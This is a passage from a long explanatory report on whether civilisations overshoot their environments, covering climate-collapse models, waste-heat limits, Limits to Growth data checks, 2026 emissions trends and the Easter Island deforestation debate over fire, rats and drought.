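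The 5 °C tolerance represents the fragility of a whole society and its ecosystems, which no one can measure for an unknown species. Savitch and colleagues therefore tried values from 0.5 to 10 °C. With tolerances below 5 °C, populations typically lost a fifth of their people in about a century or less. With a tolerance of 10 °C, this took 384 years on average, though it took less than 200 years in 22.2 per cent of cases.

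A population that loses a fifth of its people in 384 years shrinks by about 0.06 per cent a year, which is too slow to count as a collapse. Even losing a fifth in a century means shrinking by only about 0.2 per cent a year, much like the slow decline on Brander and Taylor's simulated island. However, the losses continue past a fifth, and on the planet in the second row of the table the population halves within two centuries of its peak.

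### A decline that the equations guarantee

Carbon dioxide can only rise in this model. Natural processes such as the weathering of rock would eventually remove it, but Savitch and colleagues leave them out because they take about a million years. The simulated people never change fuel, cut their emissions per head or adopt a climate policy. Savitch and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature therefore has no equilibrium while anyone is alive.

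The consequence is easy to work out for a planet that is filling up, where the remaining room limits growth. Let w be the warming divided by the tolerance. The population stops growing when R₀(N_max − N) equals N·R₀w², which gives:

N = N_max/(1 + w²)

A planet with a capacity of 20 billion and a tolerance of 5 °C can support 10 billion people after 5 °C of warming, 4 billion after 10 °C and 2 billion after 15 °C. This agrees with the second planet in the table, whose population peaks at 10.5 billion when the warming is just under 5 °C. Warming continues after the peak, so the population has to shrink. On planets with a γ below 1, the same decline starts later.

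We cannot cite these simulations as evidence that fossil-fuelled growth ends in decline, because their equations allow no other ending. They measure whether the planet's climate or its carrying capacity first limits a growing population. Savitch and colleagues say they study what triggers an Anthropocene, not how a civilisation might manage one, which would require modelling the response and its timing. They also warn that a civilisation which fills its planet is still at risk, since it may damage its surroundings in ways the model omits. Alternatively, it might slow its own growth before it fills the planet.

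The 2018 models did include a response, and they produced steady states as well as collapses. Together, the two papers make a reasonable case that a civilisation that never stops burning fuel will get into trouble, and that on some planets it will have little time to stop. How often civilisations would stop in time depends on politics, invention and foresight, and neither paper has evidence about those on other worlds.

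### Which planets count

The finding about "most" planets also depends on leaving out those with more than 5,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. Savitch and colleagues assume that a technological species must evolve from complex animals, which need air with plenty of oxygen and little carbon dioxide. They call the region where such animals could live the Complex Life Habitable Zone. According to Savitch's thesis, the 5,000 ppm limit makes the Sun's habitable zone about 65 per cent smaller than it would be if defined by temperature alone.

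This rule removes the planets where climate is least likely to cut growth short. One of them is the planet with 24,000 ppm, which Savitch and colleagues modelled as an example from what they call the danger zone. They put the limit for animal life on Earth at about 50,000 ppm and suggest that the lethal level for humans may be a tenth of that. The sweep therefore applies something close to a human limit to species that need not resemble humans. A limit of 50,000 ppm would include many more planets with a γ below 1.

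Savitch and colleagues say they do not know how universal the limit is. They write that if civilisations could arise in air with far more carbon dioxide, those worlds would not have a climate-dominated Anthropocene. One critic considered the zone too narrow a view of evolution, and they reply that the criticism was mainly about carbon monoxide. It is also uncertain whether a civilisation could get its energy by burning things in such air.

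Even inside the zone, "most" means most points on a grid of distances and temperatures. To estimate the share of real planets, astronomers would need to know how often habitable planets have 10 ppm of carbon dioxide and how often they have 4,000 ppm.

### A limit that clean energy does not remove

A civilisation that gives up fossil fuels in good time will still warm its planet in the end if its energy use keeps growing, because nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

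Waste heat is negligible now, but exponential growth would change that within centuries. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If waste heat adds Q watts to that, and the atmosphere otherwise stays the same, the temperature in kelvins rises by this factor:

T/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. Ecological simulations suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water to space.

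By the formula, reaching 6 °C takes about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, 500 times today's level. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, that would happen in about 630 years, and 42 °C would be reached in about 840. Growth of 2 per cent halves both times. Balbi and Lingam similarly conclude that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew exponentially at around 1 per cent a year. Even if machines gave off only a tenth as much heat, a civilisation whose energy use grew by 2 per cent a year would gain little more than a century.

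Solar panels also warm the planet, because they are darker than most ground and absorb sunlight that would otherwise be reflected into space. The rest of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds no extra heat. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) estimated when warming would reach 12 °C, beyond which heat stress might make most of the planet unlivable for people. If energy from fuels or nuclear reactors grows at 2 per cent a year, that happens in about 2370. Perfectly absorbing solar collectors would delay it only until about 2430, by which time they would cover 40 per cent of the planet. At 2.6 per cent growth, the average since 1850, the dates are 2290 and 2330.

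*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives a similar estimate. Humanity's energy supply doubled in 30 years. If it kept doubling at that rate, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If the energy came from sources other than the Sun, the planet would warm by about 50 °C.

The physics is sound and applies to any planet, but it shows that growth is limited, not that civilisations fail. Balbi and Lingam write that a species can keep growing until it dies out, slow or stop the growth in its energy use, or move its energy-intensive activities into space. They add that a collapse short of extinction would reduce the heat, and that a civilisation could shade its planet. A species would reach the limit only after centuries of exponential growth, which the laws of thermodynamics do not make inevitable.

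Forecasts of this kind have gone badly wrong before. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner expected waste heat to warm the Earth by 1 °C by about 2050, because he assumed that energy use would grow by 7 per cent a year, as it then was in Western economies. He also calculated that if population growth kept speeding up as it had for centuries, the number of people would become infinite in 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra explain that population growth slowed instead, and that world energy use has grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1975. Von Hoerner did not mention the greenhouse effect, which turned out to be the more urgent problem.

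Mullan and Haqq-Misra also plotted a future in which energy use levels off at around three times today's. Waste heat then never becomes important, but they estimate that greenhouse gases could still warm the planet by 4 to 5 °C.

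## Is industrial civilisation itself on an overshoot path?

The people on Savitch and colleagues' simulated planets always decline because they never stop burning fuel. People on Earth can stop, and there are good records of what they have done so far. These records can also be used to test the best-known forecast of industrial collapse, from the Club of Rome's computer model, which Flenley likened to Easter Island's history.

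### A model of the whole world

In their bestseller *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens concluded that if humanity kept pursuing economic growth regardless of the environmental damage, food supplies, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply before 2100. Their model, World3, covers the years 1900 to 2100. It builds on the work of Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who founded system dynamics (Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, 2021).

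World3 tracks population, food production, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Industry and population feed their own growth, because factories make the machines for more factories and a larger population has more children. Shortages and pollution counteract this growth, but often after a delay. Pollution takes years to reach people and crops, and a population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after couples start having fewer children.

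In the "standard run", the world carries on much as it did before 1970. Industry uses the richest ores and the easiest fuels first, so it has to devote more and more of its capital to extracting what remains. Call that share F, and let s be the share of industrial output that society invests in new industrial capital. Capital then grows each year by roughly:

growth rate = s(1 − F)/3 − 1/14

The 3 is there because World3 needs three units of capital to make one unit of output a year, and the 14 because capital lasts 14 years on average. F depends on how much of the original resource is left. If s is 30 per cent, a round figure chosen for illustration, the results are:

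| Resource left | Capital needed to extract it (F) | Growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | +2.4% a year |
| 50% | 10% | +1.9% a year |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% a year |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% a year |
| 20% | 70% | −4.1% a year |

Growth turns into decline when about 37 per cent of the resource is left, because factories then wear out faster than society replaces them. Farming and health care shrink too, since they rely on industry for fertiliser, machinery and medicines. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as hunger and poor medical care raise the death rate.

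A larger supply of resources helps only a little. The World3 model starts with enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3 per cent a year, they last about 71 years, and doubling the supply adds only 21 more. In a run with twice the resources, industry grew for longer, but pollution then damaged harvests and health and still caused a collapse.

World3 therefore includes versions of both Jevons's fear and Frank's, though they are rough because the model combines fuels and metals into a single resource and does not simulate the climate. Researchers who compare it with real data have often used carbon dioxide as the measure of pollution.

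### Fifty years of data

In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run, which ends in collapse, fitted the data best.

*Update to limits to growth* (2021), by the analyst Gaya Herrington, compared four scenarios with newer data on ten variables. Two scenarios fitted best: one with double the standard run's resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one in which rapid technical progress prevents a collapse, although industrial output still declines somewhat. The standard run no longer fitted as well as these two. The fourth scenario, in which the world deliberately limits its growth, fitted worst. Herrington cautioned that the differences between scenarios were often still small.

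Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3 itself to fit the data. *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, an unsigned commentary, describes thousands of runs that varied 35 of the model's inputs to fit eight data series. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The inputs that changed most included the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution takes effect.

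*Limits to Growth Update*, from the newsletter netzero2050, reports a more recent evaluation, which found that the book had the direction right but that the changes are coming later and more gradually. The slower pace, if it holds up, matters more than the delay because a slow enough decline is not a collapse.

Data from before the predicted peak cannot confirm the collapse. In the table above, capital is still growing by 1.9 per cent a year when half the resource has gone, compared with 2.4 per cent earlier. A slowdown this small would be hard to detect in real economic data, and it could have other causes, such as an ageing workforce. A model with no resource limit, in which growth slowed by half a percentage point, would fit the data equally well. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios illustrate the problem, since only one ends in collapse.

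Recalibration doesn't solve this. With 35 adjustable inputs and eight data series that mostly rise smoothly, many combinations of inputs will fit the past about equally well but produce different futures. The inputs that Nebel and colleagues changed most include delays, which strongly affect when the decline comes and how steep it is, but are hard to estimate from data covering a period of growth.

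A real test of the forecast should be possible soon. The website Resilience dates the start of the decline to the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. World energy demand was still rising in 2026, which suggests that industry had not begun a steep decline, but a peak could still be a few years away. The forecasters would need to commit to a date, because otherwise they could move the peak a few years later with every recalibration and predict collapse in "the coming decade" indefinitely.

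### Emissions, warming and energy in 2026

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will add 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air this year, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. It is too early to call this a peak, because the range of uncertainty given in Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Much of the decrease came from oil, after the Iran conflict disrupted supplies. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than last year.

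The longer-term trend is more encouraging. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade but only 0.3 per cent a year in the latest one. However, carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so its concentration keeps rising even when emissions are flat. The concentration will average about 427.7 ppm in 2026, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level.

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reports in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that January to September was about 1.47 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, is now adding to the heat.

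Warming could reach 2.8 °C this century under current policies and continue afterwards, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) findings reported in Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). If governments kept all their pledges, it would reach 2.6 °C. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put the figure with pledges at 2.3 to 2.5 °C. UNEP attributes the increase to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Still, the outlook has improved since governments adopted that agreement in 2015, when the world was heading for about 4 °C, according to Dawn.

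A rough calculation shows where a figure like 2.8 °C comes from. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. If emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year, they will total about 3,200 billion tonnes by 2100 and add 1.4 °C to the roughly 1.4 °C of warming so far, with natural swings averaged out. The IPCC's likely range for warming per 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27 to 0.63 °C, which would put the total for 2100 between 2.3 and 3.4 °C. To stop the warming, people would have to cut emissions to nearly zero.

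Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, by the International Energy Agency's (IEA) count. Wind and solar power grew from about 5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2015 to 15 per cent in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Their growth has continuously beaten even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Global Carbon Budget reports that wind, solar and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuel use will not fall steadily until they more than cover that growth.

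In its latest annual outlook, the IEA now expects renewables to become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). Demand for fossil fuels falls only incrementally in four of the outlook's five possible futures (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

### Has the world already overshot?

Climate officials use "overshoot" to mean temporarily exceeding a temperature target, usually 1.5 °C. UNEP now considers such an overshoot unavoidable. Whether industrial civilisation has overshot its resources is a different question, and answering it requires a standard that doesn't depend on a later decline.

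The planetary boundaries framework is the best-known attempt at one. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the state it has been in since farming began. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that people had exceeded seven of them:

- climate change
- the loss of species and living ecosystems
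- the clearing of land
- changes to fresh water
- nitrogen and phosphorus pollution
- synthetic chemicals and plastics
- ocean acidification, the newest addition

Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air remained within their limits.

This is good evidence that industrial societies cannot go on indefinitely as they are. However, the boundaries mark where the risk of harmful change starts to rise, not how many people the planet can feed. The world passed the carbon dioxide boundary of 350 ppm in the late 1980s, and since then the population has grown by about three billion and people live longer. The boundaries don't show whether people are living off accumulated stocks, like islanders felling more trees than grow back, or whether they will solve the problems before the stocks run out.

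### Fewer births

In many overshoot models, including Brander and Taylor's and Savitch and colleagues', more food or energy makes a population grow faster. Industrialisation did at first make human populations grow faster, because fewer children died, but birth rates later fell too. Nearly every country has begun or completed this shift from high to low death and birth rates, which is called the demographic transition.

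Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s. The average is now about 2.3, according to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, and more than half of all countries are below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady in the long run. The UN projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. That peak is about half the 20 billion that Savitch and colleagues assumed as Earth's carrying capacity.

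World3 already allows for this to some extent, since people in the model want fewer children as they become richer. The model's population still collapses because industry fails first.

Low birth rates do not prevent overshoot by consumption either. The countries with the smallest families tend to burn much more fuel per person than those with the largest. A simple identity, which the economist Yoichi Kaya made popular, separates the causes:

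emissions = population × (income/population) × (energy/income) × (emissions/energy)

Slower population growth reduces only the first factor. If incomes per person double while the population stays the same, emissions also double unless the last two factors shrink.

### Growth with lower emissions

Economists use "decoupling" to mean economic growth without a matching increase in environmental damage. Decoupling is relative if emissions grow more slowly than the economy, and absolute if emissions fall. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist on the Global Carbon Budget team, says countries on every continent are reducing emissions while their economies grow. Britain has roughly halved its territorial emissions since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80 per cent.

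Some of Britain's reduction happened because factories closed and it imported goods instead. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is Green Growth Happening?*, accounted for this kind of trade by counting emissions where goods are consumed. They still found 11 rich countries whose emissions fell while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019 (absolute decoupling), so emissions don't have to rise with income. At the rates they achieved, however, those countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent.

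Global progress on emissions is too slow to meet the official targets. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to keep peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8 °C. That is about 5.8 per cent a year. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, emissions per dollar would have to fall by about 8.5 per cent a year. Since 2016 emissions have risen by 0.8 per cent a year, so at the same rate of economic growth, emissions per dollar have fallen by only about 2 per cent a year.

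Missing this target would be harmful, but it would not mean that civilisation had failed. If the world reached zero emissions in 2090 rather than 2050, it would suffer far more damage, but warming would still largely stop.

### Running out of fuel

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* objected that it underestimated innovation and the discovery of new resources. They have mostly been right about fuel so far. Higher prices encouraged companies to look for more oil and gas and find ways to extract them from shale. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

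The disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 has tested how people respond to a shortage. The IEA calls it the largest energy shock in history. Evans reports that the agency's director, Fatih Birol, told Carbon Brief it is "turbocharging" electrification, because many governments now see electricity as a way to secure their supplies. Economists would expect this kind of substitution. But the shortage was caused by war rather than depletion, and a sudden shock may prompt governments to act where a gradual decline would not. Substitutes can also be dirtier than what they replace. Coal emissions rose by 0.6 per cent in 2026 while those from oil fell.

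The world also has far more fossil fuel than people can safely burn. In 2015 Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins estimated in *Nature* that burning the world's reserves would release about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that burning all the fuel people might one day extract would release nearly 11,000 billion. Burning the reserves would take about 76 years at the present rate and warm the planet by roughly another 1.3 °C. Burning all the extractable fuel would add around 5 °C. Global Carbon Budget puts the amount people can still emit before warming reaches 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions.

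The record therefore gives little support to the idea that industrial civilisation will fail by running out of fuel. Cheap oil may become scarce before electric vehicles and ships replace those that need it, and that could cause recessions and wars. But there is plenty of coal, and sunlight will not run out.

### Damage from warming

The evidence that warming causes harm is much stronger. Substitution is a weaker defence against warming because most of the damage falls on people other than those who burn the fuel.

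Delays make overshoot worse. The surface would stop warming fairly soon after people cut carbon dioxide emissions to zero, but it would not cool for centuries unless they also removed the gas from the air on a large scale. Sea level would keep rising for much longer, as ice sheets melted and heat spread into the deep ocean. If a society waited until the damage was unbearable before cutting emissions, the cuts would not undo that damage.

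On low-lying islands, "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to a UN report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

A large fall in the world's population is a much bigger claim. Savitch and colleagues assume a capacity of 20 billion people and a tolerance of 5 °C. Under their formula, a planet that has warmed by 2.8 °C can still support about 15 billion people, well above the UN's projected peak. Their death rate may also be too high. At 1.5 °C of warming, it implies about 3.7 million extra deaths a year in today's population, whereas the World Health Organization expects about 250,000 a year between 2030 and 2050. But the WHO counted only deaths from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition,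 so the true figure is probably higher than its estimate. Neither calculation allows for wars or several bad harvests in the same year.

### How likely is climate change to end civilisation?

The IPCC describes severe risks to food, water, health and ecosystems, but it gives no probability that civilisation will collapse. A few researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have estimated related risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 1,000. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on the subject in 2022, thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100,000. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they differ a hundredfold because there is so little data to constrain them.

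Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that such confidence is premature because scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little. They were particularly concerned about warming of 3 °C or more, and about food shortages, conflict and disease making one another worse. They did not claim that collapse was likely, but their argument is a good reason to be wary of very low estimates, especially since flat emissions could produce 3 °C of warming by 2100.

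Ord's definition also leaves out any collapse from which people eventually recover. The death of half the world's population would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, perhaps without easily mined coal. The chance of a collapse like that must be at least as high as the chance of a permanent one and could be many times higher, but nobody has a well-founded estimate of it.

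## What is the Easter Island collapse story, and what happened to the forest?

Diamond's version of the ecocide thesis relies heavily on Flenley's pollen studies and on Flenley's book with Bahn. In Diamond's account, Polynesians settled a thickly forested island by about 900 CE and multiplied to 15,000 people or more. They cut down the palms faster than the trees grew back, to clear land for gardens, to get wood for fuel, canoes and houses, and to move their statues. Without big trees they could no longer build canoes for fishing offshore. Rain washed away the bare soil and harvests shrank. Hungry clans went to war and toppled one another's statues, and in the 1600s the population crashed.

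People were telling parts of the story before there was any evidence for it. *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Pacific Ocean)* (Hunt and Lipo, 2013) points out that the French explorer La Pérouse, who spent a single day on the island in 1786, blamed its bareness on the "imprudence" of the islanders' ancestors. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo are archaeologists who have dug on the island for years, and they are the most persistent critics of the ecocide thesis.

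| Step in the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Palms once covered the island | pollen in lake mud, casts of palm roots, charred wood and nuts |
| People cleared them | charcoal, burnt palm stumps, early visitors' reports |
| The soil washed away | layers of displaced soil |
| Moving statues used up the timber | the size of the statues, and trials with sledges and rollers |
| Famine and war followed | oral tradition, fallen statues, obsidian points |

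Physical evidence supports the loss of the forest far better than it supports the human disaster. Ethnographers wrote down the traditions of famine and war mostly in the early twentieth century, after slave raids and disease had killed most of the people who could have passed them on.

Early visitors' accounts can be read either way. In 1722 the Dutch first mistook the island's parched grass for sand. Once ashore, they called the island "exceedingly fruitful" and listed bananas, potatoes and thick sugar cane, but no large trees. But one member of the expedition reported tracts of woodland in the distance. Hunt (2007), in *Rethinking Easter Island's ecological catastrophe*, reports that a visitor in 1868 saw rotting trunks that he took for coconut palms. Hunt suspects they were the last of the native palm species.

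Both camps accept that palms dominated much of the island and that nearly all of them disappeared after people settled there. The German researchers Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork estimate that forest covered about 80 per cent of the land and contained almost 20 million palms. They estimated the number of palms by counting root casts where these are best preserved and scaling up, so it could be far from the true number. The pollen is also consistent with woods growing only around the island's lakes, marshes and wetter coasts. The camps disagree about when and why the trees disappeared, and how much the islanders suffered as a result.

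### The pollen record

Pollen settles on lakes and sinks into the mud, so a core drilled from the lake bed records which plants grew nearby, with the oldest pollen at the base. Flenley and his colleagues took cores from the island's three wet craters. They found abundant palm pollen for tens of thousands of years, then an abrupt change to grass pollen.

That abruptness was misleading. Valentí Rull, a palaeoecologist in Barcelona, explains in *The deforestation of Easter Island* (2019) that several thousand years of mud were missing from the early cores at Rano Raraku, the crater where the islanders carved their statues. Mud from long before the clearance therefore lay almost directly beneath mud from after it. Rull and his colleagues have since recovered nearly continuous cores from all three craters.

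| Crater | Height above sea level | History of the palms |
|---|---|---|
| Rano Raraku | 80 m | slow decline from about 450 BCE, faster from about 1200 and 1450, gone by about 1550 |
| Rano Kao | 110 m | sharp losses around 1050, 1350 and 1600, with some regrowth in between |
| Rano Aroi | 430 m | forest spread from about 1400 to 1500, then vanished between about 1520 and 1600 |

The new cores show that around 1500, the land near the statue quarry was almost bare, but the forest at Rano Aroi, high on the main volcano, was at its thickest. Islanders would still have seen plenty of trees, though fewer than there had once been. This makes Bahn and Flenley's claim that whoever felled the last tree could see that it was the last less plausible.

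Most archaeologists now think Polynesians arrived between about 1200 and 1280, so they can't have caused a decline that began in 450 BCE or the losses at Rano Kao around 1050. Rull suggests that drought caused the later losses but doesn't rule out brief earlier visits, partly because pollen from American weeds appears before the Polynesians arrived. Hunt's explanation is that lake mud often contains old carbon, which can make a sample appear centuries older than it is.

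Evidence from dry land is more consistent. Hunt compiled 42 radiocarbon dates for erosion and palm remains from two teams' fieldwork, and the dates cluster after 1200. The archaeologist Catherine Orliac examined almost 33,000 charred plant fragments and found that people burned wood until about 1650, then switched to grasses and other soft plants. So most of the clearance probably happened between about 1250 and 1650.

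If forest covered 80 per cent of the island's 164 square kilometres and took 400 years to clear, the islanders and their rats removed about a third of a square kilometre a year. Even if there were 20 million palms, the island lost 50,000 a year, or about 17 per person in a population of 3,000. People who used fire could easily manage that, so the loss of the forest is not evidence that the island ever held 15,000 people.

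Brander and Taylor's model leaves most of the forest standing if its settlers land in 1250. Fire and rats could also be the cause of deforestation that the model is missing. Clearing land by fire destroys far more trees than people can use, and rats can prevent the trees from growing back.

### Clearance by fire

At Rano Raraku, charcoal was scarce until about 1200 and then increased as the palms declined. At Rano Aroi, the forest disappeared during a burst of intense burning, which stopped once the trees were gone. On the Poike peninsula, at the island's eastern end, Mieth and Bork found no burnt palm trunks older than about 1280, but they found signs of fire and gardening in the same places from after that date. Mann (2008) treats the destruction of forest and soil from about 1200 as the clear sign of agricultural settlement.

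*Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* compares changes in palm pollen with estimated human numbers, and finds that population growth best explains the decline in palms. It concludes that the need for farmland was the main cause. However, a correlation cannot rule out rats as a cause, because they were eating seeds during the same centuries.

Hardly anyone denies that the islanders burned forest. The open question is whether it would have grown back if they had brought no rats.

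### Rats

Polynesian rats arrived with the settlers, either as stowaways or as food. Flenley and his colleagues noticed gnawed palm nuts in the 1980s but left open how much rats had contributed to the loss of the forest. Hunt argued in 2006 and 2007 that rats might have done more damage than axes and fire.

He starts with evidence from Hawai'i. According to the dates he used in 2007, palm forest on the 'Ewa Plain of O'ahu collapsed between about 900 and 1100, but people did not settle there until after 1250. Rats had reached the plain by about 900, and there is little charcoal from local fires until after the trees declined. If this is right, rats destroyed a lowland forest almost by themselves.

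Archaeologists have since revised the dates and now think Polynesians reached Hawai'i in the 1200s. Hunt and Lipo's 2013 account puts the start of the forest's collapse at around 1200. These dates reduce the rats' head start from centuries to a century or less. Still, the palms had nearly vanished before local fires became common, which is hard to explain if farmers burned the trees down.

Living palms also provide good evidence. After conservationists removed the rats from Inner Chetwode Island in New Zealand, the number of nikau palm seedlings in six test plots rose from 25 in 1994 to 348 in 1996. Near the Hawaiian island of Moloka'i, a rat-free islet has a dense stand of young and old palms, while a neighbouring islet with rats has a few old palms and a single young one.

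On Rapa Nui, rats would have found millions of nut-bearing trees and almost no predators. Hunt used the density of rats on Kure Atoll, 45 to 75 an acre, to calculate that Rapa Nui could have held between 1.9 and 3.1 million. The newest model, in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025), gives 11.2 million within 47 years of arrival. That is about 275 an acre, more than three times the highest density on Kure. The figure looks high, even though Kure has less for rats to eat.

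The number of rats matters less than the share of seeds they ate. In the 2025 model, the palms could not regenerate if rats ate 95 per cent of their seeds. Suppose a palm with plenty of space would leave R adult offspring in its lifetime if there were no rats. If rats eat 95 per cent of its seeds and nothing else changes, it leaves R/20. The forest can then recover if R is above 20, but fails to replace itself if R is lower. Nobody can measure R for an extinct palm, so losing 95 per cent of seeds might have prevented the forest's recovery or only slowed it.

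Mieth and Bork made two objections in 2010. Hunt had found tooth marks on every palm nut he examined in the island's museum, but they replied that such nuts came from caves, where rats could gnaw them for years. Only 10 per cent of the nuts they dug out of buried charcoal layers had been gnawed. They also found that new palms had taken root above the remains of a fire from around 1280 to 1390, when rats were already on the island.

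Hunt and Lipo answer that critics have misunderstood how rats eat seeds. According to A-Z Animals' *New Study Reveals the Real Culprit of Deforestation on Easter Island*, they point out that a rat marks only a small part of the shell, so when a gnawed nut breaks up, most of its fragments have no tooth marks. This is a fair answer to the 10 per cent figure, since counting marked fragments will underestimate the number of nuts that rats ate, but it doesn't explain the second generation of palms.

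The forest's expansion at Rano Aroi is another difficulty for a theory that relies mainly on rats. Palm pollen there increased sharply between about 1400 and 1500, well over a century after rats arrived. The forest then disappeared in about 80 years, amid heavy burning. Rats could have stopped new palms from growing by eating seeds and seedlings, but the old palms would not all have died within 80 years as a result.

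The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Hunt and Lipo accept that rats alone would probably not have wiped out the palms, because the rats' numbers would have fallen as their main food became scarcer. In terms of Brander and Taylor's model, rats lowered the forest's regrowth rate, and people removed the standing trees. How much each contributed probably varied from place to place, and it may never be possible to say which did more.

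### Drought

Diamond gave climate little weight, because in 2005 there was hardly any direct evidence of how the island's climate had changed. There is now a good deal of such evidence. The sediment in the lake at Rano Raraku has a gap from about 1570 to 1720, probably because the lake dried out. Rull (2024), in *The Rapa Nui Little Ice Age drought*, reports that chemical changes in the peat at Rano Aroi also indicate that the peat was exposed to air between about 1520 and 1710.

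The most direct measurement comes from Stein, Curtin and colleagues, in *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025). They used the wax that plants make for their leaves, which survives in mud and preserves the hydrogen of the water the plants took up. Some hydrogen is a heavier form called deuterium. Years with many large storms bring more rain to the island, and that rain tends to contain less deuterium. Modern measurements on the island give this relation:

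D = 7.9 − 0.014 × P

P is annual rainfall in millimetres, and D is the deuterium content of the rain compared with a standard, in parts per thousand. At Rano Aroi, the wax implies that D was about 10.4 higher between 1550 and 1720 than between 1200 and 1550. Dividing 10.4 by 0.014 gives a drop in annual rainfall of roughly 750 mm. The same method gives a drop of about 620 mm at Rano Kao.

These are large reductions for an island that now gets about 1,100 mm a year. The drought of 2010 to 2017, which dried out Rano Raraku, had a shortfall of only about 370 mm. The exact size of the older drought is uncertain, because rainfall explains only about a quarter of the modern year-to-year variation in D. But wax from two craters, the gap at Rano Raraku and the chemistry of the peat all point to a long dry period beginning in the 1500s.

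They don't show that drought destroyed the forest. By 1550 the palms at Rano Raraku had gone and those at Rano Kao had already suffered their worst losses. Drought could have made the last large forest, at Rano Aroi, easier to burn and slower to recover. The palms didn't grow back when wetter weather returned. Hunt also notes that palms had survived on the island since the last ice age, through much larger changes in climate.

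The drought may explain more about the statues. When Rano Raraku dried up, Rano Kao still held water, and Rull thinks many people moved there, away from the soft rock they had used for carving. Around 1600 or later, a new religion centred on Rano Kao, the Birdman cult, replaced the worship of statues. Clan chiefs competed each year to obtain the season's first tern egg, and the winner held the highest authority on the island. This was a major political change, but it need not have involved a famine. It is also hard to call it a collapse of political complexity, because a new order took over and, according to Stein and colleagues, the building of statue platforms declined gradually from about 1550 into the 1700s.

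### Food and soil after the trees

Losing the forest could have harmed the islanders by ruining their soil, depriving them of canoes, or removing wild food, and each possibility needs its own evidence.

Erosion certainly happened. Daniel Mann's team examined 19 places around the island and dated severe soil loss to between about 1200 and 1650. Mieth and Bork think people abandoned some areas of Poike after 1400 and returned to parts of them between about 1500 and 1675.

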